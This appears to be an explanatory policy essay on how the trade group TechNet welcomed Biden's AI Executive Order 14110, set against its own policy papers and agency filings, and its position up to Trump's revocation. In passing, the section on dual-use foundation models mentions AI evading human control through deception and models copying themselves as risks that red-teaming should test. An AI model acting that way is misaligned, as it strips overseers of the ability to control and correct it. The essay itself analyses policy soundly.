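# TechNet's welcome of Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 and its position when the order was revoked

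## What the executive order required, and whom TechNet represents

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. TechNet, a US trade association of technology company chief executives and senior executives, lobbies federal and state governments. It welcomed the order just before the signing, in a press statement from its president and chief executive, Linda Moore. The order required less of companies than its length suggests, and both how much TechNet committed itself to by welcoming it and whether TechNet's position changed after the revocation depend a good deal on those requirements.

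### What a president can order

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the officials who work under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but lawyers and courts accept that he has it. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a report for Congress's research service, an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. So a president can tell the Department of Commerce to write a guideline with few constraints, but he generally needs authority from a statute to make a private company hand over information.

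An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. A new president can revoke it at once, for any reason, by signing another order, without a vote in Congress. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can end this cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia.

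Biden used an executive order because Congress had failed to agree on AI legislation, according to *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. At the signing ceremony, Biden (2023), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, called the order "bold action" and added that "we still need Congress to act."

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, also limited agencies to what existing law and available money allowed, and it gave nobody a right to sue the government under it. Biden could direct his own departments but only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to act.

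### Company duties and agency tasks

Executive Order 14110 required more than 100 specific actions from over 50 federal entities, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). The actions fall into eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

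Nearly all of this work fell to officials. The main duty the order itself placed on companies was the reporting requirement in section 4.2(a), though several others might follow if agencies wrote them into rules. These possible rules mattered most to cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring these providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities. Agencies were also to require researchers with federal life-science funding, as a condition of the money, to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers who follow a federal screening framework.

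### Reporting under section 4.2

Biden based the main duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defense. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, Title I of the act allows the government to make companies prioritize certain contracts and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Title VII allows it, among other things, to assess the industrial base, which in practice means asking companies questions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden used Title VII rather than the much more coercive Title I.

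That clause, section 705, lets the president require reports from "any person" where he finds them necessary to administer the act. The wording is very broad, but administrations had mostly used it for one-off surveys of a single industry. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, mentions that Commerce had surveyed the AI industry this way once before, in 1994. Indefinite reporting was new, and it drew objections. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the act is an emergency statute and that the government should not use it in peacetime for purposes remote from defense production. Bullock considers this a fair policy objection but a weak legal one, since nothing in the act rules out continuous surveys and Congress has expanded the act's definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure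 and homeland security.

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), usable in many contexts, and able to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer added safeguards for users.

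Qualities like these are hard to establish before a model exists. Until Commerce worked out its own technical conditions, the order therefore applied a cruder test, the amount of computing used:

| What triggered a report | Threshold in the order |
|---|---|
| Training a model | more than 10^26 operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in total |
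| Having a computing cluster for AI training | capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic calculation on whole or decimal numbers. The limit for biological models is a thousandth of the general one. A cluster with exactly the listed capacity, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general limit for models of 10^26 operations.

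Hardly any companies exceeded the order's thresholds when Biden signed it. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, just below the threshold for models. Almost a year later, Commerce estimated in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies."

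A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated threats. It had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to copy and run the model, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce, was to write guidance for those tests. Until the guidance existed, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on specific dangers: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself. Owners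 of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

At the signing, Biden described the order as stricter than its text. He said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before the government allowed their use, and that they would share independent test results. Section 4.2 requires companies to report red-teaming results, including those from tests they ran themselves, but it has no approval step and gives Commerce no power to hold back a model whose results look bad. A trade group could therefore welcome the order's duty to report and still oppose a licensing system.

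Commerce conducted the first round as a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. The rule it proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey quarterly. A company with qualifying plans for the next six months would have notified the department by email and then had 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce estimated that this would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Bullock calls the rule a "dry, common-sense, procedural measure," but notes that the questions could go beyond the listed topics and that companies that ignored them would risk civil and criminal penalties.

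Leading AI companies had already promised some of this earlier in 2023, in voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their systems. In the order, Biden instructed the State Department to encourage allies to support similar commitments. As Bullock puts it, the companies' commitments obliged them to share only what they wanted, when they wanted. Section 4.2 replaced that discretion with a legal duty for the small group of developers above the threshold.

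### The programs for agencies

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, procedures for red-teaming, and a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). The framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, and the new guidelines were meant to promote "consensus industry standards." But Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and told White House officials to coordinate steps toward making those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. Federal agencies would have to follow minimum risk practices, derived partly from the framework, when they used AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety.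 The order also asked for recommendations on applying those practices to AI bought from vendors.

The order also included help for the industry. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data, models and training materials for researchers, drawn from government and private sources. The Department of Energy was to set up a pilot program aimed at training 500 new researchers by 2025. On immigration, Biden asked for faster visa processing for people coming to work on or study AI, clearer routes for experts and startup founders, and continued work on modernizing the H-1B program for skilled workers. In several of the immigration provisions, he only asked a department to "consider" a change.

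The order directed the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to each run a pilot using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. In health care, it called for a task force to draw up a strategic plan, a program for tracking clinical errors caused by AI, and a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. The Department of Education had a year to produce guidance on AI in schools, including a "toolkit" for education leaders. Moore's statement on the order focused on programs like these, which cost TechNet's members little or nothing.

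### TechNet and its members

TechNet calls itself a "national, bipartisan network" of technology executives. A CNET article reproduced in TechNet's press round-up that week lists Amazon, Apple, Box, Cisco, Dell, eBay, Google, HP, Meta, Samsung, Verizon and Zoom among the members. More recently, TechNet has had nearly 100 member companies with over 4.5 million employees, according to its profile page *Linda Moore*, in fields from e-commerce and cybersecurity to energy, venture capital and finance.

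TechNet lobbies in Washington and in all 50 state capitals, so a federal order was never its only concern. Its entry on LegiStorm, a service that tracks Congress and lobbying, lists offices in Washington, Sacramento, Austin, Boston, Denver and several other cities. Moore directs the association's strategy and speaks for it in public. She previously worked on presidential campaigns, in the White House and on Capitol Hill, and TechNet's *President and CEO* page describes her as having a long history in moderate Democratic politics. She attended the signing ceremony.

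By then TechNet was also funding "AI for America," a $25 million campaign to promote AI's current and future benefits and persuade Americans that it was already improving their lives. Both the campaign and the statement on the order came from an organization with a large stake in how the public and the government saw AI.

TechNet's statements should not be read as the view of each company on its membership list, because the order affected those companies very unevenly. Even if all 15 companies that Commerce thought might have to report had belonged to TechNet, most members would have had nothing to report under section 4.2. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named Google among the companies that would have to disclose their training and testing of future large models. A venture capital firm or an online marketplace had no obvious reason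 to weigh that duty as Google did.

Large companies also belong to several associations, which can disagree. On the day of the signing, NetChoice, another technology trade group, attacked the order as an "AI red tape wish list" that would stifle new companies. Axios noted that NetChoice's members included Meta, Google and Amazon, which also belonged to groups that had welcomed the order. All three appear in CNET's list of TechNet members. They were therefore paying dues to groups that praised and condemned the order on the same day, and neither group's statement establishes what the companies themselves thought. Google's own response was more guarded than either. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the company was reviewing the order and was confident that its existing practices would align with the order's principles.

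## What TechNet told the press in October 2023

TechNet responded to the order much more warmly than Google did. On October 30, TechNet released a five-paragraph statement "in advance of" the order, in which Moore welcomed the order and raised no objections.

### The October 30 statement

Moore began with AI's benefits, listing uses she described as already under way, including protecting critical infrastructure, defending against cyberattacks, speeding up vaccine development, raising crop yields and predicting severe weather.

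In the second paragraph she called it "crucial" to recognize and address the "genuine risks associated with AI," but she didn't name any. She could have meant biased hiring software, or the biological weapons and automated cyberattacks that Biden's officials had in mind when they wrote section 4.2. People who want voluntary guidelines and people who want licensing could both agree with her sentence. Still, she conceded that the risks were real, which the order's harshest critics did not do that day.

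In the third paragraph, Moore made her main claim. She argued that the United States must lead the world in AI investment, development and deployment so that other countries use the technology responsibly, and that the order "will strengthen America's AI leadership." She didn't exempt any part of the order from this claim, and her reasons were worker training, foreign talent, access to research tools, cyber defense, and better health care and education. She added that TechNet had "long championed" the policies on training and talent, so she was partly praising measures TechNet had asked for.

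Moore closed by thanking Biden for his "continued leadership on AI," offering to work with the administration as it carried out the order, and pointing to the policy framework TechNet had released the week before. The offer had practical value because the order left much for officials to settle later. Commerce still had to define which models companies would report, and to consult the public on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The Department of Labor had to ask industry which occupations were short of American workers. A trade group expecting to take part in those consultations had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials running them, so some of the warmth may have been tactical.

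### The provisions Moore praised

Everything Moore praised corresponds to a measure in the order (Federal Register, 2023), though several of the measures are more modest than she described.

| What Moore praised | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Investment in upskilling and training | Priority for AI education and workforce development within existing National Science Foundation programs; a pilot to train 500 researchers; a Labor Department report that includes options for more training |
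| Attracting and keeping talent | Faster visa processing; a program to find and recruit AI experts overseas; a guide to immigration options for them |
| A lower barrier to AI research | A pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days |
| Stronger cyber defenses, "especially in the financial sector" | Two pilots using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems; a Treasury report on AI-related cyber risks for financial institutions |
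| Better health care and education | Priority for certain health grants; two three-month competitions for AI that improves veterans' care; guidance for schools |

The training "investments" came with no new money because Biden could not appropriate any. He instead told the National Science Foundation to "prioritize available resources." Moore did not mention that, in the same part of the order, Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for employers on job losses, workplace monitoring and the collection of data about employees.

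Her phrase about the financial sector is the hardest to match to a provision in the order. The closest provision gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks, which would give banks advice but no new defenses. The American Bankers Association was already helping the Treasury bring financial executives together to discuss those risks, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Biden directs federal agencies to consider new regulation of AI* (2023).

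### What she left out

Moore did not mention the reporting duty in section 4.2. She also left out the planned reports from cloud providers on their foreign customers, the steps toward mandatory safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, the guidance on labeling AI-generated content, the measures against discrimination in housing and lending, and the passage encouraging the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use its powers over competition in AI. These were the parts most likely to cost TechNet's members money or limit what they could do.

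The statement contains no warning about compliance burdens or overregulation, and the words "burden," "compliance" and "regulation" do not appear in it. Moore comes closest to a reservation in promising to offer recommendations so that AI policies would "strengthen our global competitiveness," which implies that some policies might not.

Moore committed TechNet to the view that the order as a whole was good for American AI. Her silence on the reporting duty doesn't show that TechNet supported it, since trade groups often praise the parts of a policy they like and save their complaints for the officials who will write the details.

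### What the public could read before the signing

Biden began his remarks at the signing ceremony at about 2:50 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). TechNet's statement gives no time, but the words "in advance of" suggest that Moore wrote it before the White House published the full text. Andrews reports in *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI* that the White House released a fact sheet first. The CyberWire's running account of that day's reactions, *The US Executive Order on artificial intelligence is out*, also describes the order as "initially available" as a fact sheet.

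Moore may therefore not have seen the final wording of the order, which ran to more than 100 pages, and her statement can't be treated as a considered verdict on its details. Others who commented early qualified their praise. The Record's *White House prepares broad AI order including security and safety rules* quotes the head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that the order "seems on track" to be a remarkable effort. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official, told Andrews that he found much to encourage him "in the fact sheet" and hoped that the order would also include strong protections in criminal justice. Moore wrote without such qualifications that the order "will" strengthen, bolster and improve.

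However, lack of information cannot explain her silence on the reporting duty, which was the first item in the White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The press had the news even earlier. An official had briefed reporters on the Sunday, and *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described the duty at 6:11 on Monday morning.

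Reporters had also obtained a draft dated October 23. Bloomberg Law's *Biden AI Order Empowers Agencies to Hit Wide-Ranging Risks* (2023) described the duty on October 27, three days before the signing. The South China Morning Post ran the same Bloomberg story as *Biden to sign executive order*, with the duty in its headline. Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) drew on the same draft and noted that Biden planned to use computing power as a threshold.

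Moore may have known more than the fact sheet contained. She singled out the financial sector, which the order's text mentions but the fact sheet does not. Officials may have briefed TechNet, or its staff may have read the leaked draft. But a single phrase is weak evidence for either, and she could have been guessing at how banks would benefit from a general cybersecurity program.

### Moore's interviews

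Moore was just as positive in interviews that week, and more willing to talk about regulation. She told DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, that the administration was "providing a really good foundation for A.I. policy," especially while Congress was deadlocked. The House had just spent three weeks without a speaker. "Foundation" implies that more policy would follow, but the quote doesn't show whether she wanted Congress to write Biden's requirements into law or replace them with something lighter.

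On Scripps News the day after the signing, she called the order the most sweeping action in recent memory and said it would "definitely put in place new regulations that will govern AI going forward." She added that American technology companies "like to say, AI is too important not to regulate."

It is less clear what she meant by regulation. In the same interview she said that companies had already put in place "their own internal regulations," and she connected the testing and evaluation of AI systems with the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. She did not mention that the largest developers would now be legally required to report their test results. Her remarks seem inconsistent with the view that AI needs no rules, but they do not show which binding rules TechNet would accept.

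These quotations come from a press round-up that TechNet compiled, with cuts in the Scripps remarks, so Moore may have added qualifications that her staff left out. But TechNet was willing to complain about regulation in public. The round-up includes a Bloomberg Law report on comments that TechNet sent to the US Copyright Office that week, which argued that a statutory licensing scheme for AI training material would create an "intractable economic problem" and lead companies to invest in friendlier countries. TechNet's statement on the order, issued the same week, did not argue against overregulation.

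Moore was still praising the administration in February 2024. In the Washington AI Network's *TechNet CEO Linda Moore on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she said that Biden and his team "really deserve a lot of credit" for taking charge of AI regulation and securing commitments from companies while Congress moved more slowly. TechNet was by then answering agencies' requests for comment, and she called the agencies "incredibly thoughtful." Commerce had begun its mandatory survey of AI developers a few weeks earlier.

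### How other groups responded

Other business groups welcomed the order with reservations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's main general business lobby, called it a step toward a sound regulatory framework, "but more work needs to be done." Tom Quaadman, who led its technology arm, liked some of the same things as Moore, including the effort to attract skilled workers. But he objected that Biden's short, overlapping deadlines for agencies would leave too little time for outside comment and lead to badly informed rules. He also warned the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as a license "to do as they please." He said agencies must respect the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's principle that they need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

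Quaadman did not mention the reporting duty either, so Moore's silence on it was not unique to TechNet. That silence is weaker evidence of TechNet's position than the fact that Moore made no complaint at all.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) offers a closer comparison because Apple and Google belong to both SIIA and TechNet. Its response suggests that Moore could have objected to parts of the order without giving up any of her praise. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* quotes SIIA as giving the order "top-level support." Like Moore, SIIA's Paul Lekas welcomed wider access to AI research and the changes to immigration policy. He was also pleased that the review of foundation models focused on high-risk uses. But he said the requirements on the private sector were "not well calibrated to those risks" and would impede innovation, and he opposed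 the instruction to the FTC on competition.

In fairness to her, these groups may have had the full text when they commented. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, evidently needed only the fact sheet to raise concerns about overregulation. The CyberWire reports that he published his criticism on the morning of October 30, before the ceremony, and the sentence on visas that he quoted with approval appears word for word in the fact sheet. He warned of a "death by a thousand cuts" for AI policy as agency after agency extended its oversight.

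NetChoice rejected the order outright. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" and accused Biden of using worries about AI as an excuse to expand presidential power. NetChoice added on social media that a "knee-jerk reaction" could block life-saving technologies and help China (The Washington Times, 2023).

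Szabo overstated some of this. He claimed that bureaucrats could shut down any investment in AI on a whim, but section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop a model. He also complained that Biden had not examined how existing rules could apply to AI, but the ABA Banking Journal notes that Biden asked financial and housing regulators to consider using the powers they already had to make sure that AI systems complied with existing laws against bias in lending. Szabo had a stronger case when he said that the order would make federal regulation more complex, since Biden had told dozens of agencies to produce guidance and, in some cases, to propose rules.

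Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, was also more specific than Moore in supporting the order. He wrote that "such a heavy emphasis on testing and evaluating AI systems seems good," because "you can't manage what you can't measure," according to The Washington Times. Anthropic was building the kind of large models that section 4.2 was meant to cover. Moore, who spoke for companies with very different stakes in that section, did not endorse its testing provisions as Clark did or criticize its demands on companies as Lekas did.

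## The reservations in TechNet's policy papers and agency filings

TechNet is much warier of regulation in the policy framework that Moore pointed to at the end of her October 30 statement than in the statement itself. TechNet's press release presented the framework as coming ahead of an executive order expected "on Monday," so it is not a response to the order's final text. The five-page framework sets out what TechNet would accept from federal policymakers and what it would oppose.

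### The 2023 framework

TechNet did not oppose all new AI rules. It wanted them to fill gaps in existing law and to deal with "known or rationally-anticipated harms." Its main limits were these:

| What TechNet wanted | Its reason |
|---|---|
| Government approval of commercial AI systems only in proportion to the risk of the intended use | Broad approval requirements would entrench the leading companies and stifle innovation |
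| Extra disclosure to users or regulators only for high-risk applications that existing rules do not cover | One rule cannot fit every system while the technology is changing, and disclosure can expose trade secrets and personal data |
| No mandatory audits by independent third parties yet | AI auditors have no established credentials, and some developers' internal audits are better |
| No private rights of action, which let individuals sue companies that break a rule | Businesses of all sizes would face abusive and frivolous lawsuits |
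| No additional bias rules in areas such as housing, employment and consumer finance | Civil rights laws already apply, and new rules would duplicate or contradict them |
| One consistent federal approach | Differing state laws could impede innovation |

TechNet also asked Congress to authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource, pass a national privacy law, and create a visa for foreign students with advanced science and technology degrees from American universities. It wanted the government to hire more AI experts. Without legislation, Biden could meet some of these requests only in part, with a pilot of the research resource and faster processing of existing visas.

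TechNet also supported telling users when content is AI-generated, although it noted that companies were still working out how and when to do so. The order fit this position well, since section 4.5(a) called for a report on existing and possible techniques for labeling and detecting such content, according to NIST's *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. But Moore did not mention labeling in her October 30 statement, so her omission of a provision is weak evidence that TechNet disliked it.

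The press release for the framework was also selective. It listed TechNet's support for labeling and its wish to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but not its objections to audits, private lawsuits and broad approval requirements. It promoted "measures to identify, track, and mitigate" bias without mentioning that TechNet opposed new legal duties on bias.

### Where the order crossed TechNet's limits

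The clearest conflict is over disclosure. TechNet wanted to confine new disclosure rules to applications whose compromise, misuse or destruction would probably lead to loss of life or liberty or have significant legal effects. Section 4.2 of Biden's order instead tied its reporting duty to computing power. TechNet did not work through an example of a rule based on computing power in its framework, so this comparison is an inference from the two texts, not TechNet's own complaint.

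Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the order's threshold, and sells it only for drafting marketing emails. Section 4.2 requires the developer to tell Commerce about the training run, the security of the weights and the red-teaming results, regardless of how customers use the model. Under TechNet's test, the developer would owe no extra disclosure, because a fault in email software is unlikely to lead to anyone's death or imprisonment. Now suppose a second company uses 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold, to train a model that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and sells it to courts. Section 4.2 does not apply to this model, but TechNet's test would allow a disclosure rule if no existing rule covered such software.

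Biden's officials had a good reason not to wait for a model's use to become clear. A model sold for writing emails might also help someone write malware, and a thief who copied its weights could use it for purposes the developer never intended. A developer also knows how much computing power it plans to use before the model has any customers. TechNet applied its own test to "applications," and a model still in training has none. That weakens a reply TechNet could have made, that its test covers "misuse" and that a model able to help build a biological weapon is high-risk by any standard.

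The order also came close to crossing a second limit, TechNet's view that the government should promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary model. Biden wanted the framework to shape safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and parts of those guidelines might become mandatory. Nothing would bind a company until an agency acted, however. TechNet's own position was also less firm than the word "voluntary" suggests. In a filing that June, TechNet (2023) had advised that any future AI regulations should use the framework as a model.

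The order stayed within most of TechNet's other proposed limits on regulation. Section 4.2 did not require developers to get approval or hire outside auditors. On bias, Biden mainly asked regulators to consider using their existing powers, which was close to what TechNet recommended. The order's call for new minimum practices in the government's own use of AI was harder to reconcile with TechNet's limits.

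TechNet's points about private lawsuits and state laws concerned statutes that Congress and the states had not yet written. The order created no right to sue AI companies. It also did not override any state's AI law, which a single national approach would probably have to do.

Lawyers call this preemption, which means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can bar the states from legislating on a subject altogether, or it can set a minimum standard that they may exceed, which would leave some of the patchwork of state laws in place. TechNet did not use the word in the framework or choose between these versions. It had been more explicit about privacy in June, when it wrote that Congress "can expressly preempt state laws" and cited a think tank's estimate that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years.

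The argument for preemption is strongest for small companies that sell nationwide and cannot afford to track every state's rules. The main argument against it is that states often act when Congress does not, so replacing their laws with a weak federal one could leave people less protected. Biden's order did not settle the dispute, so TechNet could welcome it without conceding anything on preemption.

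### Whether to require independent audits

TechNet's objection to mandatory audits also predates the order. TechNet made the argument in its June filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable, and reused most of the wording in the framework. It argued that AI auditing had no credentialing system like the one in financial services and that sophisticated developers' internal programs "far surpass third-party options." It said that requiring audits before the market matured could lead to national security threats, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate reports.

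Other trade groups shared the concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told NTIA it had "strong apprehensions" about any such mandate and wanted more research, standardization and practitioners first. BSA (2024), a software trade group, asked NIST to revise its draft recommendations on independent audits.

On the other side, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, expected audits to play a role in AI much as they do in finance, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) argued that companies that design and deploy AI must show that their products are safe and effective, and keep showing it throughout a product's life.

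Davidson and TechNet both compared AI auditing to financial auditing, and each had a point. Financial auditors have recognized qualifications and agreed standards to check accounts against, and in 2023 AI auditors had neither. But TechNet didn't say how to tell when the market would be mature, and few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire them. Its claim about internal programs is also weaker than it sounds, because although a developer's staff may well know more than an outsider, they work for a company that loses money if they find a serious fault.

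The security concern depends on how much access an auditor needs. Handing over a model's weights creates a real risk of theft, much greater than the risk of letting an outsider query a finished model. TechNet rejected mandatory outside scrutiny for the time being, but it evidently accepted some on a voluntary basis, because in the framework it supported the White House's voluntary commitments on letting third parties find and report vulnerabilities in the most powerful models.

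### Comments to the budget office

TechNet acted almost at once on Moore's offer to work with the administration. Two days after the signing, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published draft guidance on the government's own use of AI. In it, OMB (2023) spelled out the minimum risk practices the order required.

In comments dated December 5, TechNet (2023) repeated Moore's praise for the order almost word for word. It also applauded OMB's plan for a chief AI officer in each agency to remove barriers to responsible AI and promote its benefits. It then raised two main objections.

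One reservation was about broad opt-outs. OMB wanted agencies to review when people should be able to opt out of an AI system. TechNet replied that requiring a "manual" version of every automated system was "neither technically feasible nor practical." It also said broad opt-outs would weaken the business case for AI and could help foreign adversaries overtake the United States. It asked OMB to base any manual alternative on the known risks of each use.

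That request was reasonable, but the argument for it was exaggerated. Reviewing when to offer an opt-out is much less demanding than duplicating every system by hand, and TechNet had copied most of the passage from its June filing, which answered a question from a different agency, NTIA. When an automated system wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person also has good reason to want a human to review the case.

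TechNet's other objection was to the definition of "Rights-Impacting AI," which covered systems whose output is the basis for decisions about access to services such as health care, finance and government benefits. TechNet feared that the definition would catch low-risk tools, including software that sorts expenses for tax purposes, matches people with financial experts or reads data from forms. It also defended automated scheduling at work. Some of these examples are weak, since the guidance covered only agencies' use of AI and sorting expenses does not normally decide whether anyone gets a loan. Reading forms is a better example, but an error in reading a benefits application could lead to someone being denied the benefit, which is a reason to keep such software within the rules.

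### The February 2024 filing to NIST

TechNet's *NIST AI Executive Order* (2024), a letter dated February 2, answered NIST's request for information about its tasks under the order. TechNet praised the order in nearly the same words as in December, but urged NIST to keep new guidance within existing law and not to "seek to extend" it. The worry had some basis. Although NIST's guidelines are voluntary and cannot extend the law by themselves, Biden had asked other officials to base requirements on NIST's work.

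TechNet's most practical request was that NIST precisely define terms such as red-teaming, field testing and provenance tracking (recording where content came from), in line with international technical standards. The definitions could affect what the largest developers had to report, because section 4.2 of the order required them to share the results of red-teaming based on NIST's guidance.

TechNet also wanted a single definition of AI across government. In June 2023 it had recommended NIST's definition, but now it preferred one that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had issued in November. This was more an update than a reversal, because NIST had adapted its definition partly from an older OECD one.

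TechNet asked NIST to consider the "potential implications" of its policies for small and mid-size businesses, but did not propose exempting them. It also asked NIST to distinguish the responsibilities of the companies that develop AI from those of the companies that deploy it and the people who use it.

TechNet still called mandatory audits "premature," but it dropped its claim that internal programs are better and its warning about national security. Its remaining objection was that "appropriate technical standards and conformity assessment requirements" did not yet exist, which created a risk of stolen trade secrets and inaccurate reports. This objection is easier to satisfy because it weakens as standards appear, and the order had assigned NIST some of the work of developing them. However, TechNet may simply have fitted its argument to an agency that writes standards, and it did not promise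 to support mandatory audits once the standards existed.

In TechNet's press statement on the filing, Moore thanked Biden again and mentioned the request for clear definitions but not the objection to audits.

TechNet voiced some reservations in public as well as in its filings. In June 2023 it quoted Moore as saying that AI rules should avoid overly broad requirements. In September 2024, when NIST was drafting guidance on the misuse of powerful models, she said that the draft "falls short in clarifying" the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, according to TechNet. Moore seems to have been more willing to criticize an agency's technical draft than a president's signature policy.

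### Commerce's reporting rules

No comparable TechNet criticism of the reporting duties themselves has emerged. In January 2024 Commerce proposed the rule on cloud providers and their foreign customers. Eleven associations, including SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce but not TechNet, objected in a joint letter, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). They argued that criminals would give false identities and that providers lack ready access to the details of customers' AI training that the rule would require them to report. They also asked Commerce to move the AI reporting requirements into a separate rule.

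The quarterly reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024 conflicted most directly with TechNet's framework, although Commerce had made the rule narrower than the order in one respect. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would cover clusters with network links of at least 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order.

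Other groups pressed for less frequent reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, supported the rule's aim but asked for reporting once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports because it saw too little justification for quarterly ones. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds, an objection closer to TechNet's own reasoning.

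Commerce took comments until October 11. TechNet's (2024) press releases from that summer and early fall include its September comments to NIST but nothing on the Commerce rule, and its announcements from late October to December do not mention the rule either. TechNet may have filed a comment without announcing it, or left the matter to associations with more to say. TechNet had grounds to object under its own principles, but there is no known filing in which it did.

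## What TechNet said before and after the order was revoked

Commerce never finished its quarterly reporting rule. Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 within hours of returning to office on January 20, 2025, as he had promised during his campaign. TechNet had praised the order without reservation when Biden signed it, but there is no known public TechNet statement for or against the revocation to show how much that praise meant. The best evidence of its view is what it asked Trump for before and after he revoked the order.

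### How Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked Biden's order that day along with a long list of others in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions," according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). He left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks that dealt partly or wholly with AI, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity.

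The reporting duty for the largest developers remained in effect until the order was revoked that Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. Agencies had already finished most of their other tasks. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the newspaper that the order's work "is completed, whether or not it's rescinded."

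Revoking an order does not cancel the guidance that agencies wrote under it, so Trump addressed the guidance separately on January 23, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct his policy of "global AI dominance." Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. The budget office, OMB, had 60 days to revise its guidance on agencies' use of AI. TechNet had commented on a draft of that guidance. The advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan.

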